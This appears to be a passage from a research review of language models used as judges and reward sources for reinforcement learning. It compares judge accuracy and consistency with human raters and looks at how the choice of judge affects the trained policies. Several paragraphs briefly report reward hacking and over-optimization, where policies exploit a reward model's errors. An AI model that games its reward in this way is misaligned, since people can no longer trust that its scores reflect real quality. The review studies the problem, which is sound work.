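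For the first three benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the texts. Some rewrites kept the meaning but added whitespace or changed the wording or length. On the two harm benchmarks, other rewrites changed the content so that the correct verdict flipped. The judges also scored exact copies, to show how much their verdicts varied when the text stayed the same. For AgentHarm, models edited the agent's messages so that the record broke or met the rubric, and a person checked the edits. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected one.

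| Judge | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 37.3% | 60.5% | 69.4% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.2% | 62.3% | 63.5% | 81.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.6% | 73.9% | 78.8% | 90.6% |

No judge was reliable on all four benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the essays and worst on FORTRESS. Llama 4 Maverick was best or nearly best on every benchmark and by far the cheapest, so price did not predict quality well. The judges are older than today's best models, and the samples are tiny, with ten items for most tests and 16 for each AgentHarm test. If a judge gets five of ten right, its true accuracy could be from about 24% to 76%.

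Two models can have the same average accuracy but err in opposite directions. On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 records that broke the rubric and passed 15 of the 16 that met it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 and passed 12. In training, Opus would miss more of a policy's violations, and Gemini would more often deny it reward for good behaviour.

Only HarmBench clearly supports Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes do more damage than paraphrases. On FORTRESS, paraphrases did more damage. On the essays, judges gave the expected score to 60% of paraphrased essays and 35–52.5% of those with a new layout, but they also gave it to only 37.5% of exact copies, so the new layout can't have caused errors that were just as common without it.

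The essay figures also understate how useful the judges would be for training. A score of 4 counts as wrong if the expected score is 5, but under GRPO, a judge that is one point too strict on every essay does little harm. When the team generated essays for each level of the scale, the judges' scores correlated with the intended scores at 0.90 to 0.96.

### Ranking states in a game

Researchers can often calculate the correct verdict in games and robot simulations, but not for most writing. In these tasks, the policy is usually a small neural network that moves a character or a robot arm. The judge reads descriptions of two states (snapshots of the game or simulation) and picks the one closer to the goal. A reward model learns scores from these rankings, as it does with written answers.

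*Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared four judges in this way. All four are now outdated, but the experiment links a judge's accuracy to the policy's success unusually clearly. The policy had to reach a target square in three grid worlds, which had zero, one and two locked doors in the way. It had to fetch a key for each door, and the starting positions changed every time. The judges ranked pairs of consecutive states, and the researchers checked the rankings of 1,000 pairs per world against the correct order.

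| World | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral | Llama-3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No locked door | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One locked door | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Two locked doors | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Guessing would score 0.50. Adding one door lowered GPT-4's score by two points and Llama-3 8B's by fifteen, so the gap between judges was wider in the harder world. The reward models were often more accurate than the rankings they learned from, because random mistakes partly cancel out. With one locked door, the reward model trained on Llama-3 70B's rankings reached 0.97, but the one trained on Llama-3 8B's rankings reached only 0.55 because those rankings contained almost no information to learn from.

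Lin and colleagues then trained five policies with each reward. With rankings from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B, the policies learned to reach the target in all three worlds. When Mixtral or Llama-3 8B ranked each pair once, training failed in both worlds with locked doors.

The team also trained policies on three tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator: balancing a pole, reaching a point with an arm, and hopping forward on one leg. There were no correct answers to check the judges' rankings against. The choice of judge mattered less on these tasks, except for the hopper. The prompt asked the judges to compare the hopper's speed between states, and the researchers think the weaker models rewarded it for going ever faster instead of for moving forward.

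### Why conflicting rankings should earn no reward

Lin and colleagues wanted a reward that would do little harm when the judge was unsure. They measured uncertainty by asking the same question several times. Suppose the judge compares states a and b, and puts b first in a share c of the queries. If d is score(b) − score(a), the Bradley-Terry loss for this pair is

L(d) = −c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p), where p = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

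The slope of this loss is p − c, so the loss is lowest where p equals c. Solving for d gives

d = log(c / (1 − c))

If the judge puts b first in 90% of queries, the best gap is 2.20. At 75% it is 1.10, at 60% it is 0.41, and at 50% it is 0. In practice each state appears in many pairs, so the reward model's scores must fit all of them at once, but the gap still shrinks as the split approaches 50%.

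Earlier methods paid the policy the score of its current state. A state can have a high score because of comparisons with other states, even if the judge has no idea whether the latest move was a good one. Lin and colleagues instead paid the change in score:

r(sₜ) = score(sₜ) − score(sₜ₋₁)

This reward is d for a move from a to b. When the judge's rankings conflict half the time, d is 0, so the reward neither guides nor misleads the policy.

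The rewards from s₀ to a later state sₜ add up to score(sₜ) − score(s₀), because the scores in between cancel. Without discounting, a policy that walks in a circle therefore gains nothing, whereas under the older method it could collect reward by staying on a square with a high score. Both rewards still led to reward hacking when there was no penalty for each step, but the score difference was less sensitive to the size of the penalty.

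To test how much repeated queries could help, the team added random errors to correct rankings from the world with two doors. When each ranking had only a 60% chance of being right, policies trained on one query per pair got almost no reward from the game, while those trained on ten did almost as well as possible. This is plausible because ten independent queries give the right majority on 63% of pairs, a tie on 20% and the wrong majority on 17%, whereas a single query is wrong on 40%. With real rankings from Mixtral, policies also trained faster and earned higher rewards when using five queries per pair, most clearly in the world with one door.

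Repeating the query corrects only random errors. Suppose the key lies in the opposite direction from the target, and a judge rates fetching it as a step backwards. If it does so in nine queries out of ten, the move gets a reward of −2.20, and further queries will give about the same wrong value. The weaker judges on the hopper task may have made this kind of mistake. Repeated queries also add little when a judge nearly always gives the same answer, as most of the 21 judges did at temperature 0.

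Another option is to discard conflicting verdicts. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, used GPT-4o-mini to compare attempts by a simulated robot arm at tasks such as pressing a button. They gave the model each pair in both orders and dropped the pair if the verdicts conflicted, which removed 34–38% of the pairs in four tasks. When they kept these pairs as ties instead, the reward model learned less efficiently.

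Tu and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy can depend on how good the policy is. In the button task, plain labels from GPT-4o-mini matched the simulator's reward only 58.2% of the time, because early in training both attempts usually failed in similar ways. Checking each pair in both orders raised this to 64.8%. The researchers then had the model write imaginary successful attempts as extra training examples. The policy improved, its attempts became easier to tell apart, and accuracy rose to 72.3%. Some of the remaining errors may involve nearly equal attempts, since the simulator's reward ranks one higher however small the difference. The fine-tuned text judges described earlier instead lost accuracy as the answers improved.

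### Other ways to get a reward from a model

How much the choice of judge matters also depends on the kind of feedback developers request. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) compared four ways to get a reward from a language model. The model could give a preference between two states, score a state from 0 to 5, write a program that calculates the reward, or supply internal representations used to measure how similar a state is to a description of the goal. They also had GPT-4o choose actions directly, without training.

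They tested these methods on web pages, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Preferences were the only source of reward that worked in all four. Direct scores did almost as well on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack. When GPT-4o chose the actions itself, it did about as well as agents trained on preferences only on the web tasks, even though the preferences came from smaller open models, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images. A model can apparently recognise progress in a game that it plays badly.

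The choice of model mattered far more when the models wrote programs. In MetaWorld, policies trained on GPT-4o's programs succeeded 76% of the time when the prompt included background knowledge about the simulator, and 5% of the time when it didn't. With the same knowledge, policies trained on Llama 3 70B's programs succeeded 10% of the time. Policies trained on preferences from PaliGemma, a much smaller model, succeeded 72% of the time without it.

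Models gave poor preference feedback on two tasks they didn't understand, and results on familiar games would not have predicted either failure. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle, the model's feedback had little to do with good play until the prompt included hints about the new rules. In a MetaWorld task of sweeping an object into a hole, feedback from PaliGemma led to only 15% success, though fine-tuning the model on about 100 captioned images of the task improved this considerably.

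Models can differ in how well they judge even a task that looks easy. In the more recent *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), models compared two paths through a 10 × 10 grid, and the better path spent more steps on the goal square. Four Qwen2.5 models did poorly because they couldn't count the visits accurately, and in one example the totals were 68 and 71. GPT-4.1 was right on all 100 test pairs, but its sample answer used a short program to count the visits, so its advantage may come more from the program than from better judgement.

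### Judging real robots from video

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models that can process video, including two they had trained. The models were given 2,831 recordings of real robots and rated each robot's progress on its task from 1 to 5. Each model's score was its average error in points against human-checked ratings, so a lower score is better.

GPT-5 came third overall with an error of 0.81, but its error ranged from 0.28 on one set of recordings to 1.37 on another. Gemini 3 Pro came fifth overall. It had the lowest error of all the models on one set, 0.40, where GPT-5's was 1.17, but its error was about 1.4 or more on two others. The team's larger model, RoboReward 8B, was trained on similar data and had the lowest overall error, 0.67, but still came eighth on one set. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, built for robotics, came eleventh overall with 0.91.

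The team then trained a real robot arm on two new tasks, using rewards from a person or from one of two models. The table gives success rates across 20 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate judge produced much better policies. Each attempt accounts for 5 points, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Comparing the models with the person is less direct, because the person only marked success or failure while the models gave ratings.

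In simulation, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained with it. This need not conflict with the earlier finding that less accurate 0–10 ratings often trained better policies than true-or-false verdicts, because that finding compared two rating formats, while they kept the format fixed and compared versions of one model at different stages of training. When they did vary the format, ratings of progress also trained policies faster than a learned verdict of success or failure.

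### Where the choice of judge matters little

A developer can use any judge that is accurate enough for the task, even if another is more accurate. In the grid worlds, GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B differed by up to 9 points in ranking accuracy, but both trained successful policies. Judges with an accuracy of 0.65 or less failed when there were locked doors. The minimum accuracy needed is somewhere between 0.65 and 0.89, and would probably be different for another task or training method.

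Judges are more likely to clear that limit when the prompt contains what they need for the verdict, such as a reference answer, an explicit criterion or the rules of an unfamiliar game. It also helps if the answers or attempts differ clearly in quality and the verdict doesn't depend on a skill some judges lack, such as counting. These conditions come from separate experiments, so nobody knows which matters most. Judges can do badly even when a question sounds simple, and some of the worst results came from asking "is this reply safe?"

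Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human labels for the task in question. This doesn't take many labels if the candidate judges differ a lot in accuracy. With 100 labelled pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points for a judge that is right 89% of the time and 9 points for one that is right 65% of the time, small enough to tell the two apart. With ten pairs, the margins are about 19 and 30 points. The pairs should come from the policy's own recent attempts, and the check needs repeating as the policy changes.

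## Are language models more consistent raters than people?

Early studies found language models far more consistent than people, but much of the gap came from comparing each model with itself and people with one another. The results seemed to confirm Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy and model labels are biased, which implies that models are more consistent raters.

### One model asked twice, two people asked once

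Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli's *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023) used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media companies moderate content. Research assistants, crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) labelled texts using the same written instructions, deciding, for example, whether a text was relevant or which of 14 policy frames it used. On average, two crowd workers gave a text the same label 56% of the time, and two research assistants 79% of the time. Two runs of ChatGPT matched on 91% of texts at temperature 1 and 97% at temperature 0.2.

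*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) found an equally wide gap on a more subjective task. Three experts had rated 304 short arguments as low, medium or high on 15 qualities such as clarity, credibility and emotional appeal. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.40. Students given simplified definitions reached 0.37, which overstates their agreement because, when more than three students rated an argument, the researchers kept only the three who agreed best. Three runs of the same model with the same prompt reached between 0.73 and 0.99, depending on the prompt and the model (GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2).

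Those models are obsolete, but most of the recent judges that Norman and colleagues tested were about as repeatable.

Running a model twice is like asking the same person twice, because the runs differ only by chance. Two people also differ in knowledge, taste and care. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that repeated runs behave like different raters. A fairer comparison with people is the agreement between the two models in their study, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, which had an alpha of 0.38 to 0.67, depending on the prompts. The low end of that range is no better than the experts' 0.40 and the high end is clearly better, but both are far below 0.99.

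### Different models against different people

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared human raters with language models on 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Raters answered one yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it concerned taxes. The three researchers, all doctoral students, answered separately and did not discuss difficult cases. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B to the recent GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, received the same instructions.

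The table splits the studies by how well the three people agreed. The last row is calculated here from the reported averages.

| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and people, without Mistral 7B | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| How often two people disagree | 13% | 25% |
| How often two models disagree | 12% | 15% |

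On the clearer tasks, two different models disagreed about as often as two people. On the less clear tasks, the models disagreed less than people did, and they matched the people at least as well as the people matched one another. The last two rows don't correct for chance agreement, so some of the models' extra agreement could come from a shared tendency to answer "no".

Models tended to disagree on the same texts that people did. Two randomly chosen models disagreed about 8% of the time when all three people gave the same answer, and over a quarter of the time when the people split. On split texts in the clearer tasks, the models gave the same answer as the two-person majority 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the texts and the instructions, rather than from a weakness specific to people or models.

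To test this, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one unclear task, adding definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the human raters rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between them and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small, older models got worse, perhaps because they could not follow the longer instructions.

How consistent people appear also depends on who does the rating. The 165 crowd workers the team recruited agreed with the three researchers much less than the recent models did, in line with the 2023 result. Members of a trained team that had discussed its hard cases would probably have agreed with one another more than these three researchers did.

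### How a judge can seem to agree with people better than they agree with one another

Yes-or-no questions with written rules resemble rubric scoring. For open preferences, the best-known figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six chatbots. On opening questions, GPT-4 picked the same winner as a person 85% of the time, while two people did so 81% of the time.

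Both figures leave out ties. GPT-4's verdict counted as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers, so the 85% excludes the cases where its verdicts were inconsistent. With every comparison included, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. GPT-4 matched a person 66% of the time, and two people matched 63% of the time. On follow-up questions, the figures were 66% and 67%.

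Zheng and colleagues at least compared GPT-4 with individual people. Comparing a judge with the majority of several people, and then setting the result beside the agreement between two individuals, makes the judge look better than it is. Suppose that people choose the better of two answers 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

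The majority of three people is right more often than any one of them:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Now take a judge that is right only 75% of the time. Its agreement with that majority is

0.75 × 0.896 + 0.25 × 0.104 ≈ 0.70

The judge scores 70% and the people 68%, even though the judge is worse than each of them. Giving a person the same test as the judge fixes this. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) did so when it used language models to imitate crowd workers. The simulated raters matched the majority of three crowd workers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowd worker.

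A similar mismatch can arise when researchers compare a judge's repeatability with human agreement. Yagubyan reports that 86% of a judge's verdicts matched its own majority verdict, and compares this with the 81% agreement between people on MT-Bench. But the human figure compares single verdicts with each other. Two single verdicts from the judge would match only about 80% of the time (estimated here from the reported figures, ignoring ties), because either one can differ from the majority.

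### How often judges contradict themselves

In Yagubyan's study, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, but the rate varied sharply between questions. It was 2.9% on 14 of the 29 questions and 23.6% on the other 15. Verdicts were stable on knowledge and role-play questions but unstable on coding, writing and reasoning. The choices were hard because both answers to each question were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

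Setting the temperature to 0 cut the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. That removes random variation from the output, but a judge that repeats its verdict on one prompt can still reverse it when the prompt is reworded. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested a stronger kind of consistency. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 models compare every pair in both orders, so each model gave 30 verdicts on 15 pairs per question. They first counted the pairs whose two verdicts conflicted. They then tested transitivity, which means that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They measured this by the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change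 for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set. The hard set is closer to GRPO training, which compares several answers from one policy. Twenty graduate students also judged pairs of answers to a sample of 50 questions, with a different student judging each order of a pair.

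| Rater | Conflicting pairs, easy set | Conflicting pairs, hard set | Verdicts to change per question, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.8% | 33.1% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 7.9 |
| Two different people | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.5 |

On the hard set, two different people contradicted each other less often than GPT-5-Chat contradicted itself when the order of the options was swapped. A win in one order and a tie in the other counts as a conflict, as does a full reversal. Only three of the 13 models had fewer conflicts than the people. The paper's abstract reports conflicts for GPT-5 in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but its results give 44%.

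Newer judges may do better, since Claude Opus 4.6 rarely changed its verdict when Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers. The two answers in each pair came from different chatbots, though, so these pairs are more like the easy set.

The last column combines two kinds of inconsistency, conflicting pairs and circles. No ranking can contain both verdicts of a conflicting pair, so each such pair needs at least one change. For Qwen3 235B, 33.1% of 15 pairs is 5.0 changes, which leaves 0.2 for any other fault, so nearly all of its incoherence comes from the order of the answers. The people had the same rate of conflicting pairs but needed about 1.5 further changes, so their verdicts contained many more circles.

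The students' verdicts can form a circle even if each student ranks the answers consistently. Suppose one student ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If the first compares A with B, the second B with C, and the third C with A, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Feng and colleagues suspect that judges change their criteria depending on which two answers they see. When a judge first wrote one rubric for the question and then applied it to every pair, conflicts fell by 16% and the changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11%, so most of the inconsistency remained. Preferences also depended on whether the judge scored two answers separately or compared them directly. For GPT-5-Chat, the two methods gave the same preference on 78% of easy pairs but only 42% of hard ones.

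### Why steadiness is not accuracy

When a judge's verdicts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so contradictions are useful evidence against the judge. Across the 13 models, those whose verdicts were further from a consistent ranking also tended to make more errors on 599 questions with known answers (rank correlation 0.88). Consistency is weaker evidence that a judge is accurate, since a judge that always picks the longer answer, as in the earlier example, is consistent but can still be wrong.

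In the early studies, language models sometimes gave consistent but inaccurate ratings. In Gilardi and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's labels agreed between runs at least 91% of the time on average, but its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about relevance ranged from 59% to 83% between datasets. Those figures may overstate its accuracy, because the researchers counted only texts on which both research assistants agreed. Across tasks, the correlation between repeatability and accuracy was only 0.36. In the study of arguments, GPT-3.5's ratings of whether an argument gave sufficient support had an alpha of about 0.7 or more between runs, but they differed systematically from the experts' ratings.

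How a rater's errors are distributed matters as much as how many there are. Suppose that nine people judge the same pair of answers, each is right 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.65ᵏ × 0.35⁹⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 9 ≈ 0.83

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from nine. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time and always errs on the same items. One verdict from this judge is more likely to be right than one person's, but the majority of nine of its verdicts is still right only 75% of the time. A majority vote of three people would be right 72% of the time, and a vote of five would beat the judge at 76%.

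People share some misconceptions, so nine people's votes carry less information than nine independent votes would. Some of a language model judge's errors are random, and taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces them. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the judge's majority over 50 runs 87% of the time, and the majority of eleven verdicts matched it 95% of the time. But more runs only make the result more likely to match the verdict the judge gives most often, which may be wrong.

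Dubois and colleagues measured something close to this contrast. A single GPT-4 prompt differed from the majority of its own verdicts about 10% of the time, while a crowd worker differed from the majority of other crowd workers about 35% of the time. However, GPT-4 and individual people matched the human majority about equally often, at 65% and 66%. Almost all of GPT-4's differences from that majority were stable, so asking it again would have changed little, whereas asking more people would have brought the result closer to the whole group's view.

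Developers rarely pay nine people to judge one pair. Training a reward model on many similar pairs, each judged once, has a similar benefit because it also partly cancels random errors, though not consistent ones.

### What noisy labels do in training

Dubois and colleagues found that the noise in human labels matters, which means that random errors do not always cancel out. They wanted a cheap imitation of human feedback for testing training methods, so the imitation had to reproduce what happens when a policy learns from people.

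When the reward model was trained on about 10,000 pairs labelled by crowd workers, policies at first improved as their reward rose. Beyond a certain point, their reward kept rising but people liked their answers less, which is called over-optimization. When one GPT-4 prompt supplied all the labels and also evaluated the policies, no decline appeared. Researchers relying on that prompt would have concluded that they could train for much longer.

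The decline returned only when the team made its raters less consistent. The team built 13 simulated raters from different models and prompts, then randomly flipped 25% of the training labels. Over-optimization was strongest with both changes, though flipping labels alone seemed to cause some of it.

Random flips don't change which answer wins on average, but they weaken the evidence. If the simulated raters prefer an answer 90% of the time, after the flips they prefer it

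0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best gap between the two scores falls from 2.20 to 0.85. The reward model must find this smaller signal among more contradictory labels, and 10,000 pairs may not be enough to do it well. The team's hypothesis is that the resulting errors in the reward model give the policy something to exploit. GPT-4's apparent immunity needs some caution, because it evaluated policies trained on its own preferences, and an evaluator with the same biases as the training labels can't reveal that a policy has learned them.

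People then compared the policies' answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003.

| Labels used in training | Share of comparisons won, judged by people |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| 13 simulated raters with 25% of labels flipped | 43% |
| None (the policy before reinforcement learning) | 44% |

Of the two sets of simulated labels, the more consistent one trained the better policy. But the crowd workers' labels trained a better policy than either, although they were far less consistent than GPT-4's. One likely reason is that the evaluators came from the same pool of crowd workers, so the human labels contained information about the evaluators' tastes that GPT-4 lacked. The work dates from 2023 and used small policies. A year later, Lee and colleagues found no such advantage for human labels.

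The more recent *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that human labels help most when people have guidelines and tools. It started with a reward model and added preference pairs checked by either language models or people. Checking by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while checking by people raised it by 2.3. In a separate experiment, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. Guidelines written for each pair increased the gain to 1.1, and a full procedure with search engines and language models as tools increased it to 3.2. Unaided people were therefore not much better than the models. The advantage came from careful checking, which would help most when answers contain facts that can be checked.

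Adding labels helps more with some kinds of preference than others. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement. They note that this partly matches another team's finding that more data kept improving reward models on objective preferences, such as which answer is correct, but not on subjective ones. Neither result tests why, but a plausible explanation is that extra labels cancel out errors on objective questions and mostly confirm that people disagree on subjective ones.

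### When people disagree because they want different things

Suppose that 60% of users prefer a short answer, 40% prefer a detailed one, and each user's preference is stable. Two users picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A judge that always chooses the short answer is perfectly repeatable and agrees with a random user 60% of the time. Its agreement is higher only because it ignores the minority's preference, yet the two measures make it look like a better rater than a person.

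This difference affects the reward. Labels from these users put the short answer first 60% of the time, so the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap between the two scores is 0.41. Another merit, such as an extra correct fact, can easily outweigh that. If the judge puts the short answer first every time, no finite gap fits its labels best, and training pushes the two scores as far apart as it can. The policy would then give up much more to be brief. Human labels record that the preference is weak, although a single score still ranks the short answer higher for everyone, including the 40% who prefer the longer one.

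Clearer instructions can't settle disagreements over preferences the way they settled the ambiguous coding task. If the question is whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, a better definition tells raters what the researchers mean. An instruction to prefer short answers would also make raters agree, but it wouldn't change what any of them wants, and whoever wrote it would have decided whose preference counts. Nakamura and colleagues studied questions like the one about domestic politics, with three coders from one university, so their results are little guide to how a whole population would divide over values.

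Researchers can't always tell error from a real difference of opinion from the votes alone. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's reasoning to people who had disagreed with its verdict. They called the verdict reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own in only 34%. Some of those willing to change had probably missed something, and others may have yielded to a fluent explanation. In many of the remaining cases, people found GPT-4's verdict reasonable but still preferred their own.

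One judge at temperature 0 can't be used to identify such cases, because it gives a contested item the same definite label as an easy one. Disagreement between models is more informative, since it tends to occur on the items that divide people. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using it to choose which items people should review. In a training reward, one judge's confident label is also least likely to represent what users want on those items.

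## Does changing the judge change the model that is trained?

Judges that score the same answers differently may still train similar policies, so the direct test is to repeat the training and replace only the judge. The result also depends on who grades the finished policies and on chance, because two training runs with the same judge produce slightly different policies.

### Early experiments with larger and smaller judges

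Lee and colleagues made such a comparison with Google's PaLM 2 models, which are now obsolete. The policy was PaLM 2 XS, the smallest version they used, and they trained it to summarise Reddit posts. The judge was the large version, PaLM 2 L, in one run and an XS model, the same size as the policy, in another. In both runs, they trained a reward model on the judge's labels.

The large judge's labels matched human preferences on 78.0% of pairs and the small judge's on 62.7%, but the policies trained with them differed much less. Human evaluators preferred the large judge's policy to the starting model 71% of the time and the small judge's policy 68% of the time, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.07). Under the Bradley-Terry model, those rates imply that the large judge's policy would win about 54% of direct comparisons with the small judge's. The reward model probably averaged out some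 of the small judge's errors.

How judgements were turned into rewards made more difference than the size of the judge. When the small judge scored answers directly during training, people preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 74% of the time, and to the policy trained with the small judge's reward model 60% of the time. Label quality still mattered. In a further test, two policies differed only in how well their labels matched people's preferences, and training on the better labels produced a significantly better policy. Lee and colleagues caution that this compares only two policies.

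*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) used early versions of GPT-4 and Claude as training judges, or "critics". Each policy first learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other prompts, the critic compared the policy's answer with GPT-3.5's. The policy then learned from these preferences through direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Feedback from either critic could raise a policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than 10 points.

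That doesn't show that the two critics were interchangeable, because each critic also judged the evaluation. GPT-4 graded the policies trained on GPT-4's preferences, and Claude graded those trained on Claude's, so the two sets of win rates can't be compared.

Sharma and colleagues chose this arrangement to give AI feedback the best chance of working. Even so, policies trained only to imitate the critic's own answers did as well as those trained on its preferences, or better. When the critic wrote the answers for imitation as well as the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing. Much of the apparent benefit of feedback had arisen because the answers used for imitation came from GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the critic.

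They suggest one reason with a simulation of 100 possible answers ranked by quality. A policy whose answers cluster around the 40th percentile improves with feedback but remains worse than one that imitates answers from around the 80th percentile, because it rarely writes an excellent answer for the judge to reward. If a policy's answers are all mediocre, even a perfect judge can only teach it to favor the best of them.

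### Five judges with the same rubrics

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) ran a much more controlled comparison with newer models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model that had not been tuned to follow instructions, on the medical and scientific prompts and rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer one overall rating. Training used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and lasted 100 steps, or 6,400 answers in total.

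The team tested the medical policies on 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluation judge. Because GPT-4o-mini was also one of the five training judges, they later regraded most of the same answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family. They tested the science policies on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions that can be scored without a judge. The GPQA column below shows the average over ten orderings of the answer options.

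| Training judge | HealthBench, graded by GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, graded by GLM-5.3-Flash | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.257 | – | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 | 37.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | – | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 | 38.4% |

Training with each of the five judges improved the policy's HealthBench score, but the best judge produced twice the gain of the worst. The difference between those two gains, 0.043, is two thirds of the average gain from training.

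The choice of evaluation judge changed which training judge looked best. The policies trained with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek tied when GPT-4o-mini graded them, but the DeepSeek-trained policy led by 0.024 when GLM-5.3-Flash did. A policy trained with the larger GPT-4o fell from 0.335 to 0.285 under the same change of grader, level with the policy from the weakest judge in the table. Both policies trained with OpenAI judges lost more than the others when an OpenAI model no longer graded them. The overall spread between policies remained after regrading, so the evaluation judge did not create it.

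According to both evaluation judges, GPT-4o-mini trained a better policy than GPT-4o, even though it cost $0.99 for one training run and GPT-4o cost $18.42.

Changing the judge also changed the trained model's strengths. Of the three judges that the team compared by theme, the policy trained with DeepSeek did best on communication, emergency referrals, asking for missing context and global health, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini did best on complex responses, data tasks and expressing uncertainty. All five policies scored below the untrained model on conversations about clear medical emergencies, by 0.011 to 0.063.

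The science results are weaker evidence. In the team's main test, accuracy ranged from 34.5% with DeepSeek to 40.6% with the best judge, averaged over five training runs each. But that test used half of the questions, so the gap is about six questions out of 99. When the team used all 198 questions and varied the order of the options, the range shrank to 36.1–38.4%, and most margins of error overlapped. No trained model was clearly better than the untrained one. This second test used one trained model per judge, so it doesn't average out chance differences between training runs. Still, it suggests that the order of the options had inflated the gap in the first test.

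### Three judges that trained similar policies

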